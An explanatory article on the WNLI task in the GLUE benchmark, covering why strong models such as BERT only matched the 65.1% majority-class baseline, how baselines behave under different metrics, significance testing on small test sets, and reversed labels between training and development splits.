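# When strong models only match the majority-class guess: what WNLI in GLUE shows about judging a benchmark

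## The WNLI task in GLUE and its 65.1% baseline

WNLI (Winograd Natural Language Inference) is a small English reading test in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. It is one of nine tasks in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark from 2018 that gives each language system a single averaged score. From GLUE's launch until at least May 2019, no system on its public leaderboard scored above 65.1% on WNLI. A program that always answers "does not follow" also scores 65.1%.

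A constant-guess program gives every item the same answer, the most common one. Research papers also call this the majority-class or most-frequent-class baseline. Some of the systems that tied with it were the strongest of their day, while people given a short briefing scored about 96% on the same items. How the tie came about determines what it shows about the systems or the benchmark.

### GLUE and BERT

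*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine tasks drawn from existing datasets. Some tasks ask about a single sentence, such as whether it is grammatical or whether a film review is positive, and some ask how similar two sentences are. Four are natural language inference tasks, in which a program must decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). Training sets range from 393,000 examples down to WNLI's 634. Developers train a system however they like, run it on the test items and upload its answers to a website, which returns a score for each task and the unweighted average of all nine. The test labels for four tasks, including WNLI, have never been public, and the site accepts only two uploads a day to prevent developers from tuning a system to the hidden answers. Developers can use a separate development set, whose labels they can see, to choose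 settings.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google language model of the same name, trained in two stages. Pretraining uses 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The network learns to predict a selected 15% of the word pieces, most of them masked, from the words on both sides, and to tell whether one passage really followed another in the source. To fine-tune the network for one task, developers add a small output layer and continue adjusting all the weights on that task's labelled examples. For an inference task, the premise and hypothesis go in together as one sequence, and the output layer turns the network's final vector at the first position into a probability for each label.

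The larger version of BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT, the previous leader. On RTE, an inference task with only 2,500 training examples, it reached 70.1%, against GPT's 56.0%. So pretraining can help even when the training set is small, although WNLI's is only a quarter the size of RTE's.

### Winograd schemas

WNLI's material comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of near-identical sentences, or twins, with an ambiguous pronoun:

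- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The question is what "it" refers to. The two sentences differ by one word, which changes the answer from the trophy in the first to the suitcase in the second. Nearly all readers of English can answer without stopping to think. Grammar doesn't help, because both nouns are singular and inanimate, so "it" could refer to either.

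Levesque and colleagues included that swap because they worried that a programmer might find some trick, in word order or choice of vocabulary, that gave right answers without any comprehension. A program that always chooses the noun that comes first gets one twin right and the other wrong, so if the examiner picks one twin of each schema at random, it can expect to score 50%. The same is true of any rule that ignores the word that changes. A subtler program might count which words tend to occur together in a large body of text, but "big" and "small" appear in similar contexts, so the counts should give it little reason to switch from trophy to suitcase. Levesque and colleagues call this property "Google-proof", assuming that nobody has posted the answers online.

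Twin sentences protect against word statistics only if each schema is carefully written. The paper warns about a schema in which women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" in one version and "carcinogenic" in the other. The answer flips as it should, but a program can get both versions right without reading the rest of the sentence, because women get pregnant and pills can be carcinogenic. A schema in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because it was going so "fast" has a milder form of the same problem. The recommended fix is to use parties with no such link to the special word, such as a delivery truck in place of the racecar, or two people with arbitrary first names.

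### From a schema to WNLI pairs

GLUE's tasks take one sentence or two as input and, with one exception, return a label, so a question about a pronoun did not fit as it stood. Wang and colleagues recast it as inference. They took the sentence with the pronoun as the premise, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn to make a hypothesis, and labelled each pair by whether the premise entails the hypothesis. With the trophy and the suitcase the procedure gives four pairs:

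| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big. | The trophy is too big. | entailment |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big. | The suitcase is too big. | not entailment |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small. | The trophy is too small. | not entailment |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small. | The suitcase is too small. | entailment |

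As the table suggests, the hypothesis need not repeat the whole premise. In one training item shown on the dataset card for Hugging Face's *GLUE*, someone pushes a pin through a carrot. The premise ends "When I pulled the pin out, it had a hole." The hypothesis is just "The carrot had a hole", and the label is "entailment".

The conversion changes what a score measures. In the original challenge, a program picks which of two candidates a pronoun refers to. In WNLI it sees one candidate at a time, and GLUE's website marks each sentence pair separately, so a program can accept both the trophy and the suitcase, or reject both, and still get half the marks. The majority-class guess scores 65.1% by rejecting every candidate for every pronoun, so it never names a referent. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a WNLI score does not correspond systematically to a score on the unconverted task.

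WNLI is small, with 634 training pairs and 146 test pairs by the GLUE paper's count. Hugging Face lists 635 and 146, plus 71 in the development set. The test pairs come from new examples, based on fiction books, that the creators of the original challenge shared privately. The training pairs are balanced between the two labels, as one would expect from schemas with two candidates each, but 65% of the test pairs are labeled "not entailment". Sentences with more than two candidates would produce this imbalance, because each extra candidate adds another wrong answer. If every test sentence has exactly one right referent and contributes all its candidates, the 146 pairs come from about 51 sentences with nearly three candidates each.

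The test may also have lost some of the protection that twins give. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, describes WNLI as a standard evaluation on examples that resemble Winograd's, rather than a test built to foil cheap tricks in Levesque's sense. Potts would bet that real schemas could still defeat a system that succeeded on WNLI.

### The scores behind 65.1%

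The GLUE paper gives results for seventeen baseline systems. Twelve are recurrent networks, with various additions, that the team trained on GLUE's tasks, and five are ready-made sentence encoders from other groups. All seventeen score 65.1 on WNLI, although their scores differ on every other task.

No model had beaten the constant guess, so Wang and colleagues replaced the answers of all seventeen models with the constant guess's answers. An earlier version of the paper reports the models' actual scores. Nine of the seventeen tied with the constant guess at exactly 65.1, and the other eight scored between 55.5 and 64.4. Wang and colleagues retrained some of the networks between the two versions, so the lists do not match model for model.

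BERT's 65.1 on the GLUE leaderboard is the majority-class score. Devlin and colleagues explain in an appendix that they left WNLI out of their own results table because of known problems with the dataset's construction, and that for the leaderboard "we always predicted the majority class". The score therefore contains no information about how well BERT handles pronouns. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, the paper that introduced GLUE's harder successor, report that many teams also chose to submit majority-class predictions for WNLI. This was sensible for teams that wanted a high average, but it makes the many identical scores much weaker evidence of failure than they appear to be. Better evidence comes from the few trained models with published scores, and from the remark by Devlin and colleagues that every trained system on the leaderboard had done worse than 65.1.

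In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then collected five answers for each of 145 WNLI test pairs. The majority answer was right on 139 of them (95.9%). That put people 30.8 points ahead of both BERT and BigBird, a BERT variant that then led the leaderboard, which was the widest gap on any GLUE task.

In that study, on the pairs where all five workers agreed, people scored 97.5% and BERT scored 59.3%, compared with its 65.1% overall. BERT's GLUE submission answered "not entailment" for every pair. If the study scored those answers, 59.3% is the share of "not entailment" labels among the unanimous pairs, and the drop from 65.1% reflects the mix of labels rather than the difficulty of the pairs.

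Wang and colleagues report in the SuperGLUE paper that new training methods had raised models' accuracy on WNLI from the 65.1% baseline to 90.4% by the middle of 2019.

### Two meanings of "single-task baseline"

The phrase "single-task baseline" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. It can mean a reference score for one task, and for WNLI the natural one is the score of the constant guess. In several GLUE papers, it means a model trained only on one task's examples, sharing nothing with the other eight tasks. The GLUE paper uses the heading "Single-Task Training" in this second sense. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (Wang, Hula and colleagues, 2018), a large comparison of pretraining methods, does the same with the "Single-Task" row in its results.

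The difference between the single-task and majority-class baselines matters on WNLI. In that comparison, a recurrent network trained on WNLI alone got 11.3% of the development set right, while always guessing the most common label got 56.3%. (The network scored so far below chance because of an overlap between training and development items with opposite labels.) A new system that "beats the single-task baseline on WNLI" could therefore score 20% or 60%. The same study also followed the practice of substituting the most common label wherever a model did worse than that guess, "to simulate the performance achieved by not modeling the task at all". After this substitution, the two baselines have the same score in the table, and readers can distinguish them only from the text.

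### What could produce the tie

A benchmark can be weak because systems that lack the skill pass it, or because systems that have the skill get no credit for it. For example, a program that knew only word associations would pass a test whose pronouns could all be resolved by linking "pregnant" with women and "carcinogenic" with pills. Levesque and colleagues designed their schemas with such undeserved passes in mind. When strong models only tie the 65.1% majority-class baseline on WNLI, they may have the skill but get no credit for it. Evidence about one weakness is little help in judging the other. A test without shortcuts could still hide real ability, and WNLI might have both faults.

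When a model fails an evaluation, Potts asks whether the fault lies in the model or in the data its developers used to build it. For WNLI, the fault could also lie in the task format or the test itself. The model may not know enough about trophies and suitcases, or about what people do and why, to resolve the pronoun. The 634 training pairs may be too few for a model to learn the task, or may be misleading. The format may also be a problem, because a model that would choose the right noun when comparing the two might still fail to judge whether a single substituted sentence is entailed. Finally, the test may have wrong labels or too few items to reveal a modest advantage over guessing.

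Of these causes, the human score makes widespread labelling errors unlikely, because non-experts matched the labels on 139 of 145 pairs. It helps much less in deciding between the others, because the crowdworkers already knew English well before they saw their 20 practice examples and had no trouble with the entailment format. Separating the remaining causes requires varying the data, the format and the model one at a time. The first step is to establish what score the constant guess gets on each part of the data and how far above it a system must score before the difference is meaningful.

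## Computing the constant-guess score and testing whether a model beats it

### The constant guess under each metric

When the metric is accuracy, the constant guess scores the share of items with the most common answer. On WNLI that is 95 of 146, or 65.1%. Other tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE use metrics for which the score takes a little algebra to compute, and it can be surprisingly high.

F1 suits tasks in which one answer counts as "positive", for example that two sentences are paraphrases. It combines precision (the share of a program's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of positive items that the program finds) by the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A program that always answers "positive" finds every positive item, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of all items that are positive, so its F1 is 2p/(1+p). A program that always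 answers "negative" finds no positive items and scores 0.

MRPC, GLUE's paraphrase task on news sentences, is 68% positive, so always answering "paraphrase" gives 68% accuracy and an F1 of about 81. The simplest recurrent network that Wang and colleagues trained on MRPC alone scored 69.3% and 79.4. It beat the constant guess on accuracy and lost on F1. GLUE averages the two metrics, which gives the network 74.4 and the constant guess 74.5, so this is another tie, though a less visible one than WNLI's. (The 68% is a figure for the dataset. If positives made up less than 65.8% of the test pairs, the network's 79.4 would be the better F1.)

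A model can beat the constant guess on accuracy but score below it on F1, because F1 doesn't count correctly rejected pairs. Suppose 68 of 100 pairs are paraphrases. A model that correctly rejects 16 of the 32 non-paraphrases and wrongly rejects 14 paraphrases gets 70 pairs right, two more than the constant guess, but its F1 is 78, compared with 81 for the constant guess.

The best constant answer can also change with the metric. In QQP, GLUE's task of spotting duplicate questions, 63% of pairs are negative. Always answering "not duplicate" gives 63% accuracy and an F1 of 0, for an average of 31.5. Always answering "duplicate", the rarer label, gives 37% accuracy and an F1 of 54, for an average of 45.5. Wang and colleagues found a different mix of labels in the test set, so these figures are only a guide to scores on it.

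With more than two classes, SuperGLUE uses macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 for each class. The constant guess has an F1 of 2p/(1+p) on the class it predicts and 0 on the others, so with K classes its macro-F1 is 2p/(K(1+p)). This formula matches the "Most Frequent" row in Wang and colleagues' SuperGLUE results for CommitmentBank, a three-way inference task. The constant guess has an accuracy of 48.4% there, so p = 0.484 and the formula gives the reported macro-F1 of 21.7%.

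In the same row, the constant guess has an F1 of 61.1 on MultiRC, a reading task in which a program accepts or rejects each suggested answer. By the F1 formula, a program that accepts everything gets this score when 44% of the suggestions are right, so the "most frequent" label here seems to be the less frequent one. A bag-of-words model scores 0.0, the same as a program that rejects everything. On a stricter measure, the share of questions with every suggestion judged correctly, the constant guess gets 0.3% and the bag-of-words model gets 0.4%, so the 61-point gap in F1 is almost no evidence of a difference in reading ability.

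Two metrics each give the constant guess a fixed score, whatever the mix of labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. The constant guess gets 100% in one class and 0% in the rest, so it scores 50% when there are two classes. Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between answers and labels, coded as 0 or 1. A constant answer doesn't vary with the label, so by convention it scores 0. GLUE uses this metric for CoLA, its grammaticality task, where two of the ready-made encoders score 0.0.

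| Metric | Score of a constant answer with share p | On WNLI's test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p | 65.1 (always "not entailment") |
| F1, always "positive" | 2p/(1+p) | 51.8 (always "entailment") |
| F1, always "negative" | 0 | 0 (always "not entailment") |
| Macro-F1, K classes | 2p/(K(1+p)) | 39.4 (always "not entailment") |
| Balanced accuracy, K classes | 1/K | 50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0 |

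A constant guess gets full marks on SuperGLUE's gender-bias check. The check's parity score is how often a program gives the same answer when only the gender of a pronoun changes, so a program that never changes its answer scores 100%. BERT scores 97.8%, but its accuracy on those items is 51.7%, compared with 50.0% for the constant guess. Wang and colleagues warn that the parity score means nothing without high accuracy.

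### Where the majority label comes from

A developer normally chooses the label for a constant guess by counting labels in the training data. WNLI's training pairs are balanced, so the count gives no reason to prefer "not entailment". A developer who chose the label with a single coin toss would have an equal chance of scoring 65.1% or 34.9%. The development set helps little, because its most common label covers 40 of 71 pairs, and 71 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about a third of the time.

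The choice of "not entailment" therefore depends on knowing the share of each answer in the test set. The GLUE paper gives this share, and anyone could have found it by uploading "not entailment" for every pair and reading the score. But a model cannot learn it from the training pairs, because the shares differ between the training and test data. This difference is called label shift.

Random guessing needs no such knowledge. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024), Yauney and Mimno show that guessing uniformly among m labels has an expected accuracy of 1/m, however unbalanced the labels are. WNLI has two labels, so its random baseline is 50%, which seems fairer for a model that has seen only the balanced training data.

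The choice between 50% and 65.1% matters because a model can fall between them. Accuracy on WNLI's test set is

0.349 × (accuracy on "entailment" pairs) + 0.651 × (accuracy on "not entailment" pairs).

A model that is right 60% of the time in each class has an accuracy of 60%. It has some skill, since it accepts 60% of the hypotheses that follow and only 40% of those that don't. The constant guess cannot separate the two classes, yet its accuracy is five points higher. The model's balanced accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for the constant guess, and its Matthews correlation is about 0.19, compared with 0.

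Even if the developer knows the test share, following this model's "entailment" answers lowers accuracy. The model is 1.5 times as likely to answer "entailment" when that label is correct (60%) as when it is wrong (40%). Before the model answers, the odds of "entailment" are 51 to 95. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.8 to 1, so "not entailment" is still the better bet. If the model gives only a yes or a no, the developer gets the highest accuracy by ignoring it and submitting the constant guess. That remains true until the model is right more than 65.1% of the time in each class. A developer could therefore end up at exactly 65.1% by sensibly tuning a system with a weak grasp of pronouns. A model that also reports its confidence might do a little better if the developer accepts only its most confident answers.

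The same handicap appears if we count pronouns instead of pairs. Suppose, as before, that the 146 pairs come from 51 sentences with one right referent each. The constant guess then makes one mistake per sentence. A program that picks one candidate for each pronoun makes no mistakes when it picks correctly and two when it doesn't, because it accepts a wrong candidate and rejects the right one. It therefore needs to resolve half the pronouns to tie with the constant guess. Picking at random from about three candidates would resolve a little over a third. A program that resolved 23 of the 51 would beat random picking but score 61.6% on WNLI, which is below the constant guess.

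### Testing a lead over 65.1%

Even a score above 65.1% may be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error, the typical distance between the score on one draw and the score on the whole pool, is then √(p(1−p)/n) for an accuracy p on n questions. For 95 correct answers on 146 pairs, or 65.1%, it is 3.9 points. This describes how much the score might change with a fresh set of pairs, not any doubt about the 95 correct answers on this set.

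Each WNLI test pair is worth 0.7 points, so small gaps in score mean very little. SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd task also has 146 test items, and its constant-guess score is 65.1%. Wang and colleagues say that BERT does worse than the simple baselines on this task, and suggest that the small dataset and the lack of extra training data are the causes. BERT scored 64.3%, about one answer below the constant guess. That gap is too small to need an explanation, although BERT's failure to beat the baseline may need one.

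Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on other pronoun data and report 74.7% on WNLI in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. This result is harder to judge. They believed theirs was the first model to beat the constant guess. It got 109 pairs right, 14 more than the constant guess. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(3.9² + 3.6²), or 5.3 points. The lead of 9.6 points is 1.8 times that, short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. That threshold corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, meaning that equally good systems would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty.

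But the model and the constant guess answer the same 146 pairs, so a paired test is more appropriate. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard choice for comparing two classifiers. The test ignores items that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. If the two are equally good, the remaining items should split about evenly between them. If only the model is right on g items and only the constant guess is right on l items, the statistic is (g − l)²/(g + l), and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

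The lead fixes g − l at 14, but g + l could be many different numbers. Here are two possibilities that both give 109 correct answers:

| | 46 "entailment" answers | 66 "entailment" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gained / lost | 30 / 16 | 40 / 26 |
| McNemar statistic | 196/46 = 4.26 | 196/66 = 2.97 |
| p-value from the statistic | 0.04 | 0.085 |
| p-value from exact coin-toss odds | 0.054 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy on the 51 "entailment" pairs | 58.8% | 78.4% |
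| Accuracy on the 95 "not entailment" pairs | 83.2% | 72.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71.0% | 75.5% |

The published 74.7% fits either column, so it doesn't settle whether the lead is significant. With 30 gained and 16 lost, the answer even depends on which version of the test one uses. (Card and colleagues note that there are several.)

Running the test would require only one more number, g + l. Because the constant guess is always "not entailment", g + l is the number of times the model answers "entailment". Anyone with a system's answer file and its WNLI score could therefore work out g and l without seeing the test labels.

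In the table, the model with 66 "entailment" answers is better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, as its balanced accuracy shows, but its lead over the constant guess is further from significance. This is because McNemar's test compares accuracies, and the lopsided labels raise the constant guess's accuracy. The chi-squared test of independence instead checks whether a model's answers are related to the labels. Its statistic is the number of items times the square of the Matthews correlation, and the threshold is again 3.84. The two models score about 27 and 35, so neither is likely to be guessing. Even a model that gets 31 of the 51 "entailment" pairs and 57 of the 95 others right, seven fewer in total than the constant guess, scores 5.8, for a p-value of about 0.02. The chi-squared test seems better for judging whether a model has any of the skill, while McNemar's is right for judging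 whether it would score higher on the leaderboard than the constant guess.

All these p-values assume that the pairs are independent, but WNLI's aren't, because several pairs share each premise. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for related questions succeeding or failing together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only about a tenth. WNLI probably needs some correction too, since misreading one pronoun can make two answers wrong. McNemar's test avoids the problem if a program accepts exactly one candidate per pronoun, because each sentence then contributes one disagreement. With 51 disagreements, a lead of 13 pairs would not be significant (169/51 = 3.3) and a lead of 15 would be (225/51 = 4.4), so 74.7% is right at the border of significance.

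### Error bars on small test sets

Miller's error bars rest on the central limit theorem, by which averages over many questions follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this breaks down below a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy p is

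(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. *CogniLoad* (2025), a synthetic reasoning benchmark, uses it for its error bars, with z set to 1.645 for 90%.

For 109 correct answers out of 146, the Wilson interval runs from 67.0% to 81.0%, while the usual formula gives 67.6% to 81.7%. So the objection is sound, but it matters little at WNLI's size and with scores this far from 0% and 100%. It would be a more serious mistake to conclude that the model beats the constant guess because both intervals lie above 65.1%. The constant guess's score would also change with a new set of pairs, so 65.1% can't be treated as a fixed target.

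Current language models add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently on different runs. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang's worked example is HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, close to WNLI in size. For two models scoring near 50%, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant if their scores are treated as separate samples, or 8 points if the scores are paired by question. Pairing the scores and averaging many runs of each model lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Rerunning a model on the same questions cannot measure data noise, even if the scores are steady.

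Much of this improvement depends on the two models getting the same questions wrong, as language models tend to. A constant guess doesn't depend on how hard a question is, so its right answers correlate with a model's only to the extent that the model also does better on the majority class. In the WNLI example, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 5.3 points to 4.6 for the model with 46 "entailment" answers, but raises it to 5.5 for the model with 66. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free", which is fair for two language models, but the gain isn't guaranteed when comparing a model with a constant guess.

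### Choosing the best of many tries

The tests so far assume one model and one attempt. In practice, developers try many settings and report the best, and on a small test set the best of many random guessers can look skilled. Yauney and Mimno therefore propose comparing the best of t attempts with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k items right, the probability that the best of t independent guessers gets at most k right is F(k)^t. From this they calculate the best guesser's expected score. With two labels and 100 items, the best of 10 guessers averages 57.5%. With 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average that much.

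The constant guess scores 56.3% on WNLI's development set of 71 pairs. If ten models guessed at random, the best of them would score about 59% on average. A developer who tried ten settings and kept the best could therefore easily beat both the constant guess and the 50% expected from random guessing with a model that had learned nothing about the task.

Yauney and Mimno checked how often this matters by testing six language models, each with about seven billion parameters, on 16 tasks with up to 200 different prompts per task. They also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, for a total of 288 experiments. The best prompt beat the ordinary random baseline in 255 experiments, but in 56 of these (22%) it did not beat a stricter baseline, the best of an equal number of random guessers. In further trials with separate test data, a score above the stricter baseline was a more reliable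 sign that a prompt would still beat chance. However, the stricter baseline also ruled out some prompts that did work, and predictions based on it were correct slightly less often overall (79% against 82%).

The same formula applies to systems that each have a 65.1% chance of being right on any WNLI test pair. One such system would reach 109 correct just under 1% of the time. The best of six would do so about 5% of the time, and the best of a hundred more than half the time. Real systems make similar mistakes, so a hundred of them count as fewer than a hundred independent tries, but a top score on a public leaderboard could still be due to chance. SuperGLUE keeps GLUE's daily limit on uploads and adds a cap of six a month.

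Kocijan and colleagues report six WNLI scores, from 63.0% to 74.7%, and their headline figure is the highest. I don't think selection explains it, though, because they chose their settings on a different pronoun dataset, and fine-tuning on human-written pronoun examples raised the score of all three models they tried it on, by between 3.5 and 7.5 points. There is weaker evidence that the best model benefited from a large set of examples generated automatically from Wikipedia. Adding those examples raised the score from 71.9% to 74.7%, a difference of four pairs, and Kocijan and colleagues left testing its statistical significance to future work.

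Readers can make this kind of adjustment only if papers report the number of attempts. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 papers on prompting with examples from a 2023 conference. Six reported using several prompts and three said they reported the best score, but only one of those gave the number of attempts.

### How large a lead the test can detect

A model may also be better than the constant guess and still fail the test. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually want at least 80%. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement over the best score in May 2020 that a test on each GLUE task could detect with 80% power. The required improvement was largest for WNLI. The best system had scored 94.5%, so a new one would need a true lead of 5.26 points, which is nearly a perfect score. The average improvement that papers claimed on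 WNLI was 1.72 points.

That estimate is for two strong models that agree on nearly every pair. A model near 65% disagrees with the constant guess far more often, so it needs a bigger lead, roughly 13 to 15 points at the rates of disagreement in the table above. A model with a true lead of five points, and 46 "entailment" answers per 146 pairs, would pass McNemar's test only about one time in five. Detecting that lead with 80% power would take about 1,000 pairs. A real but modest advance in 2018 could therefore have gone undetected on WNLI, and failing to reach significance there is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing.

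Small gains were also hard to detect on larger GLUE tasks once scores were high. MRPC, with 1,725 test pairs, could detect gains of 1.62 points or more, but papers claimed an average gain of 0.63. Card and colleagues collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set.

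Low power also exaggerates the gains that do reach significance. In an example from Card and colleagues, a new model is two points better than the old one, and the two agree on 90% of 500 items. The test detects the difference only a quarter of the time. When it does, the measured gain is on average 1.9 times the true gain, because only gains inflated by chance are large enough to be significant. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

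## Checking for reversed labels between training and development data

A model that has learned nothing about WNLI should get about half of the 71 development pairs right. In the pretraining comparison, the recurrent network that Wang and colleagues trained on WNLI alone got only 8 right (11.3%), against 40 for the constant guess. Guessing by fair coin toss would score that low about once in 200 billion attempts. Reversing all the network's answers would have raised its score to 88.7%.

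The network scored below chance on the development set, so it had learned something closely related to the labels, but in reverse. A network that had learned nothing would score near chance. This happened because GLUE uses a reversed split, in which many development pairs have a near copy in the training set with the opposite label. A model that memorises the training pairs therefore gets those development pairs wrong.

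### How memorising leads to wrong answers

A schema about Jim and Kevin shows how this happens. It yields four pairs, and the table puts three of them in the training set and one in the development set:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset. | Jim was so upset. | entailment | training |
| Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset. | Kevin was so upset. | not entailment | training |
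| Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset. | Jim was so upset. | not entailment | training |
| Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset. | Kevin was so upset. | entailment | development |

(The division is only an illustration. The Hugging Face copy of WNLI has the last pair in its training set.)

The GLUE and SuperGLUE papers describe the overlap differently. In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues say that training and development pairs sometimes share a hypothesis. Here, the training set includes the hypothesis "Kevin was so upset" with the label "not entailment", because in that pair Jim was yelling at Kevin. A model that memorizes the label for this hypothesis and ignores the premise will get the development pair wrong. In a footnote to the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues say instead that premises from the training set often reappear in the development set with a different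 hypothesis and a flipped label. The training set also includes the premise "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset" with the label "not entailment", because that pair's hypothesis was about Jim. A model that memorizes the label for this premise will also get the development pair wrong.

Combining the two memories makes things worse. Suppose a model gives each premise and each hypothesis a number, adds the two, and answers "entailment" if the total is positive. If the totals for the three training pairs are +1, −1 and −1, the total for the fourth has to be (−1) + (−1) − (+1) = −3, so the model is wrong by a wider margin than it was right on any training pair. Any other totals that give three correct training answers also make the fourth negative. To get the fourth pair right, the model has to consider how the premise and the hypothesis relate to each other, which is the skill WNLI is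 supposed to test.

Searching for identical hypotheses finds the overlap only for some schemas. "Yelled at" and "comforted" come before the clause that becomes the hypothesis, so both premises produce the same two hypotheses. In the trophy schema, the changed word is inside that clause, so one premise gives "The trophy is too big" and the other gives "The trophy is too small". A model that is largely insensitive to one changed word will still confuse them, but the search won't find the overlap.

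### How common the overlaps are

The first 100 training rows listed by Hugging Face roughly indicate how common each kind of overlap is. Six pairs share a premise, and all six have opposite labels. No two rows share exactly the same hypothesis. Another six pairs concern the same candidate but differ by one word or phrase in both premise and hypothesis, and these also have opposite labels.

In one premise, someone takes a water bottle out of a backpack "so that it would be lighter". With the backpack as the candidate for "it", the label is "entailment". A Hugging Face listing of later rows pairs the same premise with the water bottle, and the label is "not entailment". If "handy" replaces "lighter", the label for the backpack also becomes "not entailment". A model that has memorised the last two pairs is poorly prepared to label the first correctly.

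These are all training rows, so we can't use them to count the development pairs with a match. They do suggest that most premises appear twice. If each of the 635 training rows shared its premise with exactly one other row, and the rows were in random order, 100 rows would contain about eight such pairs, which is close to the six found here.

If nearly every pair has a partner, a random split would be enough to cause the problem. If the 706 labelled rows in Hugging Face's *nyu-mll/glue* were split at random, a development pair's partner would be in the training set 90% of the time. A model that copied the partner's label, and guessed at random when the partner wasn't in the training set, would score about 5%.

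The network's 11.3% also puts a rough lower limit on the overlap. If it was wrong on every development pair with a reversed match and right on half of the others, about 55 of the 71 pairs must have had matches, and more if it got some of the matched pairs right. The word "sometimes" in the GLUE paper therefore seems to understate the overlap, unless it refers only to identical hypotheses. Shared premises probably account for most of the network's low score.

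### Why early stopping fails

Developers use the development score to decide when to stop training. In the pretraining comparison, Wang and colleagues checked it at least 100 training steps apart, saved the best-scoring version so far, and stopped after more than 20 checks without improvement. Stopping this way normally protects a model from overfitting, because the development score levels off or falls when the model begins to memorise.

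On a reversed split, memorising the training pairs pushes the development score below chance, so the saved version may be one that has hardly learned anything. A developer comparing two learning rates will also tend to prefer the one that fits the training pairs less well. A model might memorise first and learn something useful about pronouns later, but the improvement could fail to show in the development score. Since the procedure keeps the version with the highest development score, 11.3% was the network's best result at any check, and it had probably memorised most of the training pairs before the first check.

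The problem affected nearly all the recurrent networks in the comparison, including those built on ELMo, a pretrained language model that came out shortly before BERT. Of 38 development scores on WNLI, 34 were below 50% and only one reached the 56.3% from always guessing the majority class. Even a network with random, untrained weights in its main layers scored 31.0%, because the team still trained the layers on top, which could memorise training examples. The fully trained network scored 20 points lower. Most of BERT's scores were exactly 56.3% or 43.7%, which suggests a separate problem.

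If stronger models memorise more, they should do worse on WNLI. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.21 between the WNLI score and the overall GLUE score across their pretraining runs. They attribute this to the best overall models also tending to overfit WNLI the most.

The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With 21 runs, two unrelated sets of scores would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a third of the time. Recalculating from the published, rounded scores gives −0.17, which changes to −0.02 without one network. That network, which the team pretrained to predict replies on Reddit, had the lowest overall score and the second-highest WNLI score. The correlation was −0.14 for the ELMo runs and +0.45 for the BERT runs. The 11.3% score is much stronger evidence of a reversed split than these correlations.

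### Whether the split explains the 65.1% tie

The reversed labels explain the very low development scores, but the 65.1% tie with the majority-class guess is on the test set. The test pairs come from new examples, so memorised training pairs should have no counterparts there to mislead the model. A model whose guesses are unrelated to the right answers should score between 34.9% and 65.1%, depending on how often it predicts "not entailment". The trained baselines in the early version of the GLUE paper all scored in the upper part of that range.

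The split could still lower test scores indirectly, by leading a developer to keep the wrong version of a model. It could also lead a developer to conclude that a model has failed and that the constant guess is the safer submission. Either mistake would make a tie with the constant guess more likely, but neither explains why a model trained for a fixed time, without consulting the development set, would fail to beat it.

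SuperGLUE gives a partial test of the explanation. For its version of the Winograd task, Wang and colleagues made sure that the training, development and test sets had no sentences in common. If the old split had been the only obstacle, BERT should have beaten the constant guess on this version. It scored 64.3%, about one answer short of that guess, so the split was not the whole cause.

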